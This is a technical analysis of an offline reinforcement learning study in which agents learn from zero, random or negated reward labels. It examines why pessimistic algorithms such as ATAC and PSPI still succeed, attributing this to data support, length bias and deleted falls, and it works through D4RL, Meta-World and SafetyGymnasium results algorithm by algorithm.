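
"Support" is less definite in practice than in the theorem. The random noise in most of the Meta-World data follows a normal distribution, which gives every action some chance of appearing, so the constraint, taken literally, rules out almost no actions. But a real dataset is finite, and most of those actions never appear in it. In the experiments, the algorithm is therefore limited by how much data it has near an action rather than by whether the action was possible.

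The amount of pessimism required can also be very large when an action has only a small chance of leading outside the data. Suppose a risky action in the earlier example gives a reward of +1 per step instead of −1, with a 1% chance each time of ending up in the unknown state. If V = −20, taking this action repeatedly is worth about 7.5, compared with −10 for staying safe, so the policy chooses the risky action. V would have to be below about −232 for it to choose the safe one.

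The theorem deals with such cases by requiring R to be at least K/δ + 2, where K is an upper limit on how much return a policy can gain by breaking the constraint slightly, and δ is the size of the violation that the proof allows. With K = 10 and δ = 0.1, R must be at least 102, although real rewards never fall below −1. If the floor on ATAC's target values serves as the value limit in the proof, it corresponds to an R of only 2. In that case, the published runs don't meet the theorem's condition whenever a policy can gain any return by leaving the data. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the policies stay inside the data, though they still could, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

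For episodes of H steps, Li and colleagues argue that a penalty of 2H + 1 is enough to keep a policy inside its data. Their argument assumes that any policy with some chance of leaving the data spends at least one step outside it on average. This is false for a policy that leaves in only 1% of episodes and spends a few steps outside each time. In a finite problem, some penalty will always work, but it may be much larger than 2H + 1.

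Finally, the theorem assumes that training finds a policy that stays inside the support, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores the difficulty of finding one. Training a neural network for a limited time may not produce such a policy, even if the value estimates are pessimistic enough.

### The safety prediction

According to the theorem, a pessimistic algorithm will learn to behave safely, even with no information about what is dangerous, if the data contain only safe states and it is possible to stay inside their support without doing anything unsafe. Li and colleagues point out that the behaviour policy doesn't have to be safe, because a researcher can delete the unsafe steps from the data afterwards.

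Their SafetyGymnasium experiment tested this prediction by training ATAC and PSPI without the unsafe steps. The 16 datasets cover two simulated robots, a "point" and a "car", each with four tasks at two levels of difficulty. The specialised safety algorithms used for comparison trained on the full data, including the unsafe steps and their costs.

PSPI stayed within the cost limit on 6 datasets and ATAC on 9. Both far exceeded it on all four circle tasks. In the next table, the limit is a cost of 1.

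| Dataset | ATAC | PSPI | Best specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 0.69 |
| PointCircle2 | 4.45 | 2.84 | 1.05 |
| CarCircle1 | 5.51 | 5.92 | 1.73 |
| CarCircle2 | 5.96 | 5.99 | 2.53 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the circle datasets make it hard to learn a safe policy, since the specialised algorithms struggled too. That can't be the full explanation, because one of those algorithms stayed within the limit on PointCircle1, and on the other three circle tasks the lowest cost among them was less than half of ATAC's and PSPI's. ATAC also exceeded the limit outside the circle tasks, with a cost of 2.30 on PointGoal2 and costs slightly over the limit on both CarButton tasks.

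Even the policies that met the limit had higher costs than the theorem suggests. A policy that almost never left data free of unsafe steps would have a cost close to zero. The limit of 1 corresponds to a total cost of 34.29 per episode, and seven of ATAC's nine passes had costs between 0.82 and 1.00, or roughly 28 to 34 in total. The selection rule may have contributed, because Li and colleagues kept the highest-reward setting among those that met the limit, which favours policies that use up most of the allowance. They also report no runs of ATAC or PSPI on the unfiltered data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the deletions reduced the cost.

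Deleting unsafe steps leaves gaps surrounded by safe data, and a neural network may extend high value estimates across those gaps. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming a separate value for each state-action pair. On CarCircle1, ATAC earned slightly more reward than the specialised algorithm (0.66 against 0.60) but had about three times the safety cost, as one would expect if its policy crossed the gaps to collect reward. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they describe the safety results as preliminary.

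## How the data can stand in for the reward

If a robot could stay within its dataset by lying on the floor, it would satisfy the support constraint but fail the task. A dataset has positive data bias when it rules out such cases.

### The formal definition

Li and colleagues define the bias relative to a set of possible data rewards. Write r for the true reward and π* for the best policy on the true task. A dataset's distribution is 1/ε-positively biased if the following holds for every data reward r̃ in the set:

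J_r(π*) − J_r(π) ≤ ε + O(δ), for every policy π that solves the constrained problem for r̃ to within δ

"To within δ" means that the policy has a return in r̃ at most δ below the best supported policy's and spends at most δ discounted steps outside the support. The O(δ) term shrinks in proportion to δ.

A policy that optimises the most harmful reward labels in the set as far as the data allow still loses no more than about ε of true return. A smaller ε means a stronger bias, and the bias is infinite when ε is zero.

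A dataset's bias depends heavily on the set of rewards used to measure it. If the set contains only the true reward, any dataset that covers the best policy has infinite bias. The same is true of labels that rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. Strong bias is much harder to achieve with zero labels, because every policy that stays within the data then ties for best, so all of them must do the task well.

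The definition and the theorem about pessimism together imply what Li and colleagues call double robustness, which means that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a near-optimal policy if the reward labels are right or if the data have a strong positive bias.

### Expert demonstrations

The simplest source of bias is a dataset from an optimal policy. A policy can stay inside this data only by acting optimally, and Li and colleagues prove that the bias is therefore infinite for any reward labels between −1 and 1. A similar result holds for a slightly worse expert if it is deterministic, because the data then contains only one action for each state, and staying inside the data means copying the expert.

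The argument fails if the expert sometimes acts at random. Suppose the expert takes the right action 99% of the time and a disastrous one 1% of the time. A perfect clone would also take the disastrous action 1% of the time, but a pessimistic algorithm trained on negated labels could take it every time, because the action is in the data. Li and colleagues note that imitation can work well on such data even though positive bias is absent.

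*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests learned reward functions by running IQL on them. It warns that offline algorithms largely ignore rewards when the data comes only from experts, and learn much as behaviour cloning does.

### Recordings that stop when things go wrong

Data from a mediocre policy can also have a positive bias if bad behaviour cuts the recording short. Longer trajectories are then better, which is called length bias. *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, a web page about a study by Li, Misra and colleagues, describes two everyday causes of length bias. Engineers with limited time reset a robot that is making no progress, and supervisors step in before something dangerous happens.

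Li and colleagues analyse two stopping rules. Under the first, the recording contains only steps whose reward is within ε′ of the maximum. Under the second, it contains only actions after which a good policy could still get within ε′ of the best possible return. They prove that under either rule, a policy that never leaves the data loses at most ε′/(1 − γ) of true return. With ε′ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 1 on a scale where the maximum return is 100.

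Hopper and walker2d have a built-in stopping rule. A hopper episode ends when the robot drops too low, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast. Li and colleagues plotted each trajectory's score against its length and found that the score in the hopper-medium dataset was almost proportional to the number of steps.

This proportionality explains most of the surprising hopper-medium result. The behaviour policy stayed up for 457 steps on average and scored 44.3, or about 0.097 points per step. At that rate, a policy that stayed up for all 1,000 steps would score about 97, and ATAC with zero labels scored 94.0. The gain therefore came from hopping for longer at roughly the same speed.

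Walker2d-medium fits the same pattern. Its behaviour policy would score about 74 if it stayed up for 1,000 steps and earned reward at its usual rate, and ATAC scored between 72.7 and 76.8 with wrong reward labels. With the true reward, ATAC scored 86.8 in slightly shorter episodes, so the true reward improved how it walked, which the episode endings could not do.

Length bias is less reliable when several policies produced the data. Suppose a task has two steps, and two recorded policies pass through the same middle state. One earns 1 and then 0, while the other earns 0 and then 1. Both recordings earn 1 in total, but a policy can stay inside the data and earn 0 by combining the two steps that earn 0, and negated reward labels favour that combination.

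Li and colleagues overlook this case in their result for fixed-length tasks. They assume that every full-length recording is close to optimal and conclude that every supported policy is too. In the example, where the best return is 2, the recordings fall short by 1 and the joined policy by 2. The conclusion holds if a single policy made all the recordings, because the bad combination would then appear among them.

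### Goals that last forever

Length bias can favour good policies even in tasks such as pushing an object to a target, where a good policy finishes quickly. A goal with a terminal flag, like a recorded fall, is treated as a state where the agent can remain forever. A short successful recording therefore counts as endless, while a failed one that times out after 500 steps counts as finite.

Meta-World does not mark success this way by default. Li and colleagues say that without the flags they added, successful and failed attempts would all last 500 steps, so the data would generally have no positive bias. The robot-arm results therefore depend on information about success that the experimenters added outside the reward column.

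Li and colleagues suggest cutting off failed trajectories one step early, so that only trajectories that reach the goal last until the end. This one-step difference is enough to stand in for the reward when the planner has a fixed time limit. They use this rule in their grid world.

### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues' grid world, where PEVI reached the key and cloning ended in the lava, has five rows and five columns. An agent starts in the top right corner and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Reaching the key gives a reward of +1, and the agent then stays there without penalty. Touching lava gives −1, and every other action gives −0.01. An episode has 20 steps.

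The 400 lava recordings are identical and stop when the agent touches the lava. The 100 recordings that reach the key are also identical and run for all 20 steps. Cloning gets a return of −1.19, while PEVI gets 0.92 with the true labels and with all three kinds of wrong label. The best possible return is 0.92, which the agent gets by taking eight ordinary steps and then reaching the key.

PEVI computes values backwards from the last step. It sets the value of a recorded action to its average label plus the value of the next state. It gives an action with no data a floor value below the lowest return the labels could produce. The state after the lava has no recorded actions, so its value stays at the floor.

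The next table shows the calculation for an example in which the agent touches the lava on its fourth action. It leaves out PEVI's penalty for small samples, which Li and colleagues say is unnecessary in this deterministic world.

| Labels | Floor after the lava | Value of the lava path | Value of the key path |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −17 | −18.03 | 0.92 |
| Zero | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Random | −1 | About 1 | About 10 |
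| Negated | −2 | −0.97 | −0.92 |

The key path has the highest value in every row, but its margin is only 0.05 with negated labels. Those labels give the agent a reward of 1 for touching lava and −1 for reaching the key, and the floor is only just low enough to outweigh this. If the floor were −1, the lowest return that negated labels allow, the lava path would have a value of 0.03 and PEVI would choose it. Including the penalty for small samples widens the margin because it also lowers the floor.

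Suppose the lava recordings had continued for all 20 steps. With zero labels, both paths would be worth 0, and with random labels both would be worth about 10. With negated labels, the lava path would be worth 1.19 and the key path −0.92. Only the true labels would lead reliably to the key. In this example, the information that lava is bad comes from the decision to stop recording there.

### Deleting the falls

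In the hopper and walker2d experiments, Li and colleagues deleted the recorded falls from the data for the runs with wrong reward labels. This put falling outside the data's support, which gave the algorithms the same kind of information.

In Meta-World they did the opposite and added terminal flags to successes. Choosing between these treatments requires knowing whether an ending is a failure or a success. This small amount of information is about the task, and the wrong labels do not contain it.

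The deletion also complicates the comparison with the true-reward runs, which used the original data. Li and colleagues therefore ran a control that kept the true reward but removed the same transitions. They report that ATAC and PSPI did about as well with the transitions removed as with the original data. This holds for most datasets but not for hopper-random, and IQL and CQL often did much worse. The table gives normalised scores.

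| Dataset and algorithm | True, falls kept | True, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random, ATAC | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-random, PSPI | 7.2 | 17.1 | 12.3 | 17.3 | 23.5 |
| hopper-expert, IQL | 110.3 | 24.3 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 48.5 |
| hopper-expert, CQL | 101.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 66.0 |
| walker2d-medium, CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

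The deletion accounts for most of the apparent three- to fivefold advantage of wrong labels over the true reward on hopper-random. It raised ATAC's true-reward score from 5.6 to 18.8. Negated labels still have a clear advantage, but the scores for zero and random labels are within the noise of the control, whose standard error is 4.5.

Even that advantage has little to do with hopping. With negated labels, ATAC kept the robot up for 959 steps on average but scored only 30.5, whereas policies that stayed up about as long on hopper-medium scored above 90. The robot must have been nearly standing still. Support-restricted maximisation would produce this behaviour, because negated labels penalise forward movement and the deletion rules out falling.

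The control shows that wrong rewards alone can't explain all of IQL's and CQL's failures. Once the falls were removed, CQL's score on walker2d-medium fell from 81.4 to 2.1 even with the true reward, about as low as with zero labels. Wrong rewards alone also can't explain either algorithm's failure on hopper-expert, where IQL scored higher with every wrong label than with the true reward on the same transitions. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes less stable without terminal signals, though they did not test this.

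In the experiment, no hopper or walker2d run combined wrong labels with data that still included the falls. According to the theory, negated labels should then produce a policy that falls over quickly, because falling would be within the data's support and would end the penalties. If the robot kept hopping anyway, that would be evidence for another explanation.

### What the wrong labels still contain

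In theory, random labels give a robot a large bonus for staying up, although Li and colleagues say that no wrong reward encourages survival. With an average label of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a robot that never falls collects about 50 in discounted reward, while one that falls after 22 steps, the average in hopper-random, collects about 10.

This effect is well known in adversarial imitation learning, where the reward comes from a network trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how always-positive rewards encourage survival and always-negative rewards encourage ending the episode. Whether either helps depends on the task. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) distinguishes survival tasks, where a bad state ends the episode, from goal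 tasks, where the agent should finish as soon as possible. It adds that heavy penalties can lead an agent to take a shorter route to the end of the episode without completing the task.

The table applies this reasoning to the three kinds of wrong label. It describes the pull of the labels alone, before any pessimism.

| Labels | Hopper, walker2d (falling ends the episode) | Meta-World (success ends the episode) | Halfcheetah (nothing ends it early) |
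|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | None | None |
| Random, 0 to 1 | Towards staying up | Away from finishing | None on average |
| Negated | Towards falling | Away from finishing | Away from running forward |

Good results with random labels are therefore stronger evidence on Meta-World than on hopper, where the labels already reward part of the task. But the survival bonus is probably not the main cause of the hopper results, since zero labels have no such bonus and ATAC did about as well with them on hopper-medium. Drawing the labels from −0.5 to 0.5 would remove the bonus and show whether it is the main cause.

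Negated labels are the harder test. On the study's web page, Li and colleagues describe the negated hopper reward as one that penalises staying alive. But negated labels are misleading rather than uninformative, because they contain the same information as the true labels. Anyone who knew about the sign change could recover the task from them.

### Estimating the bias

The definition covers every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem, and nobody can check them all on a large task. Li and colleagues instead use an estimator that needs only three training runs, J*/(J* − the lowest return after training with wrong reward labels). The denominator stands in for ε, and the J* in the numerator adjusts for the scale of the task's returns.

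On walker2d-medium, with J* taken as a normalised score of 100, ATAC's worst wrong-label score of 72.7 gives an estimated bias of 100/27.3, or about 3.7. For the same data, CQL's worst score of 1.2 gives 100/98.8, or about 1.0, the value for a dataset with no useful bias. The lower estimate mostly reflects CQL's failure after the falls were deleted, and CQL failed there with the true reward too.

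The estimate can also be too high. With zero labels, the definition depends on the worst policy that stays inside the data, but a training run produces only one of the many policies that tie for best, and that one may happen to be good. Negated labels make the test stricter by steering the algorithm towards poor policies that the data supports, but the test still covers only the policy that training produces.

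A simpler use of the same idea is to report the zero-reward score next to the true-reward score. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* does this for every offline task, and on most of them the scores from learned rewards fall between the two.

### Harmful bias

A dataset can favour bad behaviour by the same mechanism. This would happen in the grid world if the operator stopped recording as soon as the agent reached the key, without marking the ending as terminal, but recorded the lava episodes for all 20 steps. With the true reward labels and the same floor values, the key path would be worth 0.92 − 12 = −11.08, because the data stop after the key. The lava path would be worth −1.19, so PEVI would choose it.

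Raising the reward for the key would not help, since it is already the highest the theory allows. Relabelling every step on both paths could reverse the choice at this floor, but it would fail if the floor were low enough, because only the lava path stays inside the data. The remedy is to change the recordings, for example by marking the key as a lasting goal.

Li and colleagues warn that offline reinforcement learning can reproduce gender or racial biases in its dataset, and that relabelling the data with a different reward cannot easily correct these biases. They recommend that researchers document how they collected and cleaned a dataset, so that others can judge whether it is suitable for training.

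## What each algorithm does when the reward is uninformative

Offline reinforcement learning is a setting, and the algorithms used in it have different objectives. Putting zero or negated rewards into each algorithm's update rule shows which ones become behaviour cloning and which still optimise for something else.

### Penalising distance from the behaviour policy

One large family of algorithms looks for a policy that has high value but stays close to the behaviour policy, written μ. Value here means the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the average in that state. Distance means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies match and infinite if the new policy takes an action that μ never takes. In each state, the policy maximises:

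Σₐ π(a|s) A(s, a) − β Σₐ π(a|s) log[ π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ]

The temperature β sets the price of moving away from μ. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must leave the total unchanged. So A(s, a) − β log[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] has the same value for every action, and solving for π gives:

π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) exp( A(s, a)/β )

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives this formula from an optimisation problem that limits the average divergence over the states in the data, with β as the Lagrange multiplier for that limit.

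Suppose the behaviour policy takes a common action 90% of the time and a rare action 10% of the time, with advantages of −1 and +1. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.33 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so the new policy takes the rare action about 45% of the time. If the advantages are negated, it takes the rare action about 1.5% of the time. Strictly, advantages should average zero under μ, as −0.2 and +1.8 do, but only the gap between them affects the policy. The table gives the probability of the rare action for other values of β.

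| β | True advantages | Zero advantages | Negated advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 10% | Almost 0% |

When β is very large, the formula gives behaviour cloning whatever the reward labels are, and when β is very small, it gives the recorded action with the highest advantage. At any β, actions that μ never takes have zero probability, and if all advantages are zero, the formula returns μ.

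The example also helps explain why negated labels can do little harm when the data come from a competent policy. If the common action were the good one, true labels would raise its probability from 90% to 98.5%. Negated labels would lower it to 55%, which is worse than cloning, but the policy would still favour the good action. Only a smaller β would make the policy reliably bad.

### Advantage-weighted regression

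AWR turns the formula into supervised learning. It calculates the return that followed each recorded action, fits V(s) to predict those returns, and then trains the policy to maximise:

E[ log π(a|s) × exp( (return − V(s))/β ) ]

AWR uses the behaviour cloning objective but weights each recorded action by an exponential function of how far its return exceeds the value estimate V. When every reward label is zero, all returns are zero, V settles at zero and every weight is 1, so AWR becomes behaviour cloning. Random labels have much the same effect in tasks of fixed length, because the weights vary by chance and favour no particular action. With negated rewards, AWR gives more weight to recorded actions that led to worse true returns than usual.

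AWR cannot detect when an action leads to states the data do not cover. When all rewards are labelled zero, a recorded action that leads to a dead end has a weight of 1, like any other recorded action. AWR therefore lacks the long-term incentive, described by the constrained-problem theorem, to stay inside the data.

The size of the rewards also affects AWR. Peng and colleagues keep β constant during training, so multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. Shrinking the rewards towards zero gradually moves AWR towards behavioural cloning.

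### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces IQL, which keeps AWR's weighted-cloning step but learns the values differently. AWR estimates the return from an action assuming the behaviour policy continues afterwards, whereas IQL assumes that good recorded actions follow, which lets it combine parts of different trajectories.

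IQL learns its value functions without evaluating any unrecorded action. It fits Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′), then fits V(s) to the Q-values of the recorded actions using an asymmetric squared error, which has a weight of τ when Q is above V and 1 − τ when it is below. With τ = 0.5, V is the average of those Q-values. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q among the recorded actions.

In state B of the earlier robot example, stepping was worth 1 and made up 30% of the recorded actions, while stopping was worth 0 and made up the rest. V(B) is 0.3 at τ = 0.5, 0.5 at τ = 0.7 and about 0.79 at τ = 0.9. Li and colleagues tried only 0.7 and 0.9, so their version of IQL would set V below the maximum in a case like this.

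The policy step weights each recorded action by exp(b(Q − V)), where the inverse temperature b is 1/β in the formula above. Li and colleagues tried b = 0.3 and b = 3. In state B, true labels would make the robot step 37% of the time at b = 0.3 and 90% at b = 3. Negated labels would give 24% and 2%. Zero labels give 30% at both settings, the same as the behaviour policy.

When every reward is labelled zero, repeated updates shrink IQL's Q and V towards zero, and the policy step becomes behaviour cloning. On hopper-medium, IQL trained this way performed almost the same as cloning, scoring 53.1 against 53.3. The robot stayed up for an average of 539 steps with IQL and 541 with cloning.

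Hopper-expert fits this pattern much less well. The cloned policy stayed up for 998 steps and IQL with zero labels for only 608, so IQL can't have been weighting all actions equally. One possible source of error is V(s′) for the last state of a recording. That state never appears as a starting point in the data, so nothing trains its value directly, and deleting the falls removed the signal that nothing follows. At the selected setting of b = 3, an error of 1 in the advantage changes an action's weight by a factor of 20. But hopper-medium used the same selected settings and should have the same problem, so this can't be the whole explanation.

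The choice of b also affects how robust IQL looks. Tuning on the true score selected b = 0.3, the setting closer to cloning, on 5 of the 15 D4RL datasets with true rewards and on 12 with negated rewards.

### TD3+BC

TD3+BC adds a cloning term to TD3, an online algorithm that trains a policy network to output an action with high estimated Q. The policy maximises the average over the data of:

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

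Here, a is the recorded action, and λ is a constant (usually 2.5) divided by the average absolute value of Q. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) mentions this kind of loss as another way to extract a policy from IQL's values.

Setting the derivative to zero gives π(s) = average recorded action + (λ/2) × slope of Q. If Q is flat, its slope is zero, so the policy outputs the average recorded action, as behaviour cloning with a squared error does.

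Labelling every reward zero pushes Q towards zero, but the policy may still depart from the dataset's actions, because λ grows as Q shrinks. Suppose estimation errors give one action a Q of +0.001 and another a Q of −0.001. The average absolute value is 0.001, so λ is 2,500 and the scaled values are +2.5 and −2.5. That gap of 5 is entirely noise, yet it would outweigh the cloning penalty for moving the action by 1 or even 2 units.

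The outcome depends on how much Q varies between actions compared with its average size. If the two values were 0.101 and 0.099, λ would be 25 and the scaled gap only 0.05, so the cloning term would dominate. But training on zero labels shrinks the offset that the two values share, because each update multiplies it by γ. TD3+BC with zero labels could therefore behave like a clone or like a clone with amplified noise. Li and colleagues did not test it.

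The scaling depends on the size of Q but not its sign, so negated labels push the policy away from high true reward about as strongly as true labels push it towards high true reward. Multiplying all the labels by 1,000 or 0.001 would make almost no difference, unlike in AWR.

### Conservative Q-learning

CQL's loss is a reward-fitting term plus α times a conservative term. The reward-fitting term is half the squared difference between Q and its usual target. For a recorded action a, the conservative term is:

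log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

The conservative term equals −log p(a|s), where p(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′) and the sum runs over all actions a′. The function p turns Q-values into probabilities as a classifier turns its raw scores, called logits, into class probabilities. Minimising −log p(a|s) over recorded actions is behaviour cloning with Q as the logits. The conservative term contains no rewards, so it is the same for every kind of reward label.

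A problem with one state shows how the two terms work against each other. The common and rare actions again make up 90% and 10% of the data, and their rewards are −1 and +1. If α = 0.1, the Q of the rare action is about 1.25 higher than that of the common one, so a policy that takes the action with the highest Q chooses the better action. If α = 1, the Q of the common action is about 0.66 higher, and the same policy chooses the worse action. If both rewards are zero, the common action has the higher Q at any positive α.

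CQL with zero labels should therefore favour common actions, though it need not copy their exact frequencies. The halfcheetah datasets provide the clearest test, because their episodes never end early and Li and colleagues deleted no falls from them. The table gives normalised scores.

| Halfcheetah dataset | Cloning | IQL, zero | CQL, zero | IQL, negated | CQL, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
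| random | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 | −5.4 |
| medium | 42.2 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 34.7 | 42.7 |
| medium-replay | 35.9 | 36.1 | 34.2 | 18.1 | 32.4 |
| medium-expert | 67.9 | 56.5 | 81.2 | 37.9 | 42.4 |
| expert | 92.9 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 89.3 | 94.0 |

With every reward label set to zero, both algorithms score within 3 points of behaviour cloning on every dataset except medium-expert. That dataset mixes recordings from two policies of very different quality, so a small change in how often the learned policy follows the better one can change the score a lot.

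Negated labels hurt IQL more than CQL on the medium and medium-replay data, but tuning probably accounts for much of the difference. Li and colleagues' procedure selected α = 100, the strongest cloning weight available, for CQL on all five halfcheetah datasets with negated labels, but 0.1, the weakest, on three of them with true rewards. Bad labels have little effect on CQL when it puts so much weight on cloning.

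Cloning does not fully explain CQL's results. On hopper-medium, CQL scored 89.0 with negated rewards and 55.0 with zero rewards, while cloning scored 53.3. CQL's conservative term ignores rewards, so it cannot by itself produce the difference between the two CQL scores.

### ATAC and PSPI

ATAC and PSPI train two networks against each other. The policy chooses actions with high value according to a critic, which is a network that estimates Q. The critic looks for values that make the policy look bad, but pays a penalty for disagreeing with the recorded rewards and transitions. Writing f for the critic's estimates, the two critics minimise:

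- PSPI: average of f(s, π) + β × inconsistency
- ATAC: average of f(s, π) − f(s, a) + β × inconsistency

Here f(s, π) is the estimated value of the policy's own action, and f(s, a) is the estimated value of the recorded action. Inconsistency measures how far f(s, a) is from r + γf(s′, π). β is the ATAC setting described earlier, not a temperature. The critic in the original PSPI lowers the policy's value only at the start of an episode, but the version Li and colleagues used lowers it at every state in the data.

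A small example shows how PSPI can improve on cloning when every reward is labelled zero. Suppose the data contain one state with two recorded actions. "Stay" returns to the same state, and "exit", taken 10% of the time, leads to a state where the recording stops. The discount factor is 0.9, the critic must be fully consistent with the data, and no value can be lower than −20.

Nothing in the data limits the value of the state after the exit, so the critic sets it to −20. A clone exits 10% of the time, so the critic values it at about −9.5. The value v of a policy that always stays must satisfy v = 0 + 0.9v, so it must be zero. The policy therefore learns to stay, using information from the recorded next states, which the consistency term uses even when every reward is zero.

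ATAC's critic compares the policy's action with the recorded one. A policy that copies the data exactly scores zero whatever values the critic assigns, which protects ATAC from doing much worse than the behaviour policy. If β were zero, the critic would only distinguish the policy's actions from the recorded ones, and the policy's best response would be to copy the data. The comparison also makes the incentive to avoid dead ends less direct, because the critic can penalise a policy for skipping a recorded action by giving that action a high value.

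The difference between the two rules may explain a pattern in the hopper-medium-replay results with zero labels. PSPI kept the robot up for all 1,000 steps and ATAC for 905, but ATAC scored 65.7 and PSPI only 32.4. ATAC's score per step was about the same as the data's, while PSPI's was less than half of that. One would expect this if the comparison with recorded actions kept ATAC close to the recorded gait and PSPI was free to learn any way of staying up.

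PSPI's score is close to what a robot would get by standing still. Hopper gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot stays up, so standing for 1,000 steps gives a return of about 1,000, or a normalised score of about 31. With negated labels, PSPI scored 31.0 and again stayed up for all 1,000 steps. Under those labels, standing still is better than hopping forward, but moving backwards is better still. PSPI scored about the same with zero labels, so the negated labels may have had little influence.

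In Li and colleagues' runs, both algorithms begin with 100,000 steps of behaviour cloning, so the policy is already close to the data when it starts training against the critic.

### The decision transformer

The decision transformer is a sequence model, like those used for text, trained only to make accurate predictions. It predicts the next recorded action from recent states and actions and the return collected over the rest of the trajectory, without estimating values. To use it, a researcher requests a high return and takes the actions the model predicts would go with that return. Kostrikov and colleagues group it with methods that avoid value functions and use objectives similar to that of behaviour cloning.

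Li and colleagues requested a return drawn at random from the top 10% of returns in the dataset, measured in the data reward. With zero labels, the requested return is always zero in both training and use, so it carries no information. The model then performs a form of behaviour cloning that also takes recent history into account. With negated labels, the top 10% are the trajectories with the lowest true returns, so a model that followed the request should perform badly.

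On hopper-medium, the scores were 62.4 with true rewards, 63.5 with zero rewards, 63.3 with random rewards and 62.6 with negated rewards, so the requested return seems to have had almost no effect. This is probably because one policy produced all the recordings. Two trajectories may differ in return because the robot stumbled later in one of them, and knowing the return hardly helps to predict the policy's action at the current step.

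The return should be more useful when several policies of different quality produced the data, because it helps indicate which policy was acting. On hopper-medium-replay, the score was 84.0 with true reward labels, 60.7 with zero labels, 67.8 with random labels and 68.8 with negated labels. True labels clearly helped, as expected, but negated labels did no worse than zero labels.

One explanation for the negated result is that, unless the robot falls quickly, the model soon receives requested returns unlike any in its training data. The model subtracts each reward from the requested return. If the request starts at −20 and each step has a reward of −3, the remaining request after seven steps is +1, but no robot in the negated data has a positive return ahead of it.

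On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the decision transformer scored between 78.3 and 81.1 with all four kinds of label, while IQL, CQL, ATAC and PSPI fell to between 37.9 and 42.4 with negated labels. The decision transformer's result is harder to explain here because the dataset combines recordings from a mediocre policy and an expert, which the return separates clearly. The model takes the last 20 steps as input, and these may already reveal which policy produced them and make the return unnecessary for predicting actions.

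Its scores on the robot-arm tasks were also similar across labels. With every kind of label, it opened the drawer on all attempts and inserted the peg on at most 7%. Li and colleagues suggest that it may be insensitive to the labels because it does not explicitly maximise return.

These experiments change the training labels and the request together. A more direct test would be to train the model once on true rewards and then vary only the request. If the robot behaved the same whether the request was high or low, the model would be ignoring the request.

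### The objectives compared

The table gives the behaviour that each update rule implies, before any effects of tuning or unstable training.

| Algorithm | Stated objective | With zero rewards | With negated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWR | Improve on the behaviour policy while staying close to it | Cloning | Favours recorded actions with poor true returns, more strongly at low β |
| IQL | Estimate the best value available from recorded actions, then clone with weights | Cloning, if the values settle at zero | Favours recorded actions with poor long-term true value, more strongly at high b |
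| TD3+BC | High Q and a small distance from recorded actions | Cloning if Q is flat, otherwise cloning plus amplified noise | Moves away from high true reward, limited by the cloning term |
| CQL | High return under values that are low for unrecorded actions | Favours common recorded actions | Close to cloning at high α, follows the negated labels at low α |
| PSPI | Highest return under the least favourable values consistent with the data | Any policy that stays inside the data | The lowest true return available inside the data |
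| ATAC | Greatest improvement on the behaviour policy under such values | Stays inside the data and near its usual actions | Low true return inside the data, limited by the comparison with recorded actions |
| Decision transformer | Predict the recorded action from the history and the requested return | Cloning with a memory of recent steps | Imitates trajectories with low true returns if it uses the request, otherwise cloning |

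## Cases where the reward still decides the behaviour

The three hypotheses about the effective objective predict different responses to a change in the reward labels when the dataset supports several ways of acting. They are hard to tell apart if it supports only one.

If the reward labels are negated, an algorithm that simply maximises return should learn the worst behaviour the environment allows. One that only imitates the data should behave as before, and one that maximises return within the support of the data should learn the worst supported behaviour. If the labels are all zero, an algorithm of this last kind could score anywhere between the best and the worst supported behaviour.

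Let W be the difference in true return between the best and worst policies that stay inside the data's support. If an algorithm never leaves the support, changing the reward labels cannot change its true return by more than W. When W is small, even an algorithm that perfectly maximises the labelled reward will seem unaffected by the labels, so testing whether they matter requires a dataset with a large W.

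### Hopping forwards or standing still

One such dataset is hopper-medium-replay, which contains a learner's experience from the start of training until it reached a medium level of skill. Li and colleagues note that the variety of this data gives a policy many ways to stay within it for a long time.

A hopper score can be split into points for staying up and points for moving forward. D4RL's reference returns for hopper are about −20 for the random policy and 3,234 for the expert, so standing still for 1,000 steps scores 100 × 1,020 / 3,254, or about 31, as given earlier. Anything above that comes from forward movement, since the effort penalty is tiny. Converting each score back to a return, subtracting one point per step and dividing by the number of steps gives the average forward speed.

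| Labels | PSPI score | Steps | Speed | ATAC score | Steps | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 101.4 | 1,000 | 2.28 | 101.5 | 1,000 | 2.28 |
| Zero | 32.4 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 65.7 | 905 | 1.34 |
| Random | 46.9 | 996 | 0.51 | 77.2 | 909 | 1.74 |
| Negated | 31.0 | 1,000 | −0.01 | 48.1 | 910 | 0.70 |

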